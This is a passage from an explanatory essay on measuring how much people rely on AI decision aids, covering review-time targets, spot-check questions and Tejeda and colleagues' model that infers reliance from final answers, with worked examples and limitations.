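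This need not involve dishonesty. Manzey and colleagues had trained their students to cross-check the aid, and some students apparently kept up the routine after they had stopped paying attention to it.

Employers may also set targets that shorten review times. An article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, says that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. A record of four minutes per case would then partly measure how closely the directors kept to the target.

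*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking review times along with rejection rates, training and other evidence, and combining such figures with qualitative reviews of individual cases. One way to do this would be to copy the second life-support experiment and occasionally ask a reviewer, just after she approves a recommendation, what a particular page of the file said. She couldn't answer reliably if she had only clicked on the page. But if the question were the same every time, she would soon learn to read only the line that answered it.

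### Inferring reliance from final answers

Another approach uses only people's final answers and ignores how they check. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use some cases to estimate how well a person would do alone, then infer how much she relies on the machine in others.

In the study, 60 people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as cat, boat and chair. Each person saw 192 pictures with an AI's suggestion and 64 without one. They did not record an answer of their own before seeing a suggestion. Different people saw different pictures unaided, so the researchers could estimate how hard each picture was without help.

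The first part of the model gives the probability *p* that a person would be right unaided:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *s* × *a* − *d*

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the picture's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the picture separates able people from less able ones. If *a* is 1, *d* is 0.6 and *s* is 1, the right-hand side is 0.4 and *p* is about 0.60.

The second part assumes that the person forms her own answer, keeps it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switches to the AI's answer with probability *r*. This is the reliance level, inferred instead of counted. When the AI is right, she can finish with the right answer by finding it herself or by switching to it:

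chance of a right final answer = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

When the AI is wrong, she must find the right answer herself and then keep it:

chance of a right final answer = *p* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a person working alone would get 60% of pictures right, and she gets 84% right when the AI is right. Then 0.84 = 0.60 + 0.40 × *r*, so *r* is 0.6. The full model lets *r* vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AIs she has. It estimates each person's habits partly from her own answers and partly from the whole group's.

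To check the model, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 75 other people did record a first answer, and counted how often these people switched. The pattern closely resembled the one inferred with the model. In both experiments, people followed the AI more when they were unsure and it was confident, and when it was more accurate overall. The model could also predict answers that the researchers had left out when fitting it. However, the exact rates differed somewhat between the experiments. The check also compares the model's estimates with another imperfect measure, because asking for a first answer may itself affect how much people rely on the AI, as the heart-sound trial suggests.

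The model also assumes that people spread their wrong answers evenly over the other 15 categories. But people probably mistake cats for dogs more often than for boats, and the AI may too. When both make the same mistake independently, the model can count the match as reliance. Someone who copies every suggestion without looking also has the same *r* as someone who studies each picture and always accepts the AI's suggestion, so the model can't distinguish surrendered judgment from deference.

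Later work has extended the approach. *Mix and Match* sorts people into types by how they use an AI's help, instead of describing an average user. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, published in 2025, compares each person's performance with an aid to their performance without one. It found that people processed information more efficiently when the aid's cues were valid than when they were not.

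Inferences of this kind require an accurate estimate of unaided ability. If the person above is right on 84% of pictures when the AI is right, her inferred reliance depends heavily on how well the researchers think she would do alone.

| Assumed unaided accuracy | Inferred reliance level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 68% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% |

This matters because people may try less hard when they have help. Suppose she is right on 80% of the pictures without suggestions, but takes less care when the AI is there and would then be right on only 60% by herself, and her true reliance level is 60%. Researchers using the 80% figure would infer a reliance level of 20% from the pictures the AI got right. On the pictures it got wrong, she would be right 24% of the time (0.60 × 0.40), and they would infer a level of 70% (1 − 0.24 / 0.80).

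A gap that wide would show them that something was wrong with the estimate. But in an office where the machine is nearly always right, there would be few wrong recommendations to reveal the problem. The estimate would then be close to 20%, and the staff would look far more independent than they were.
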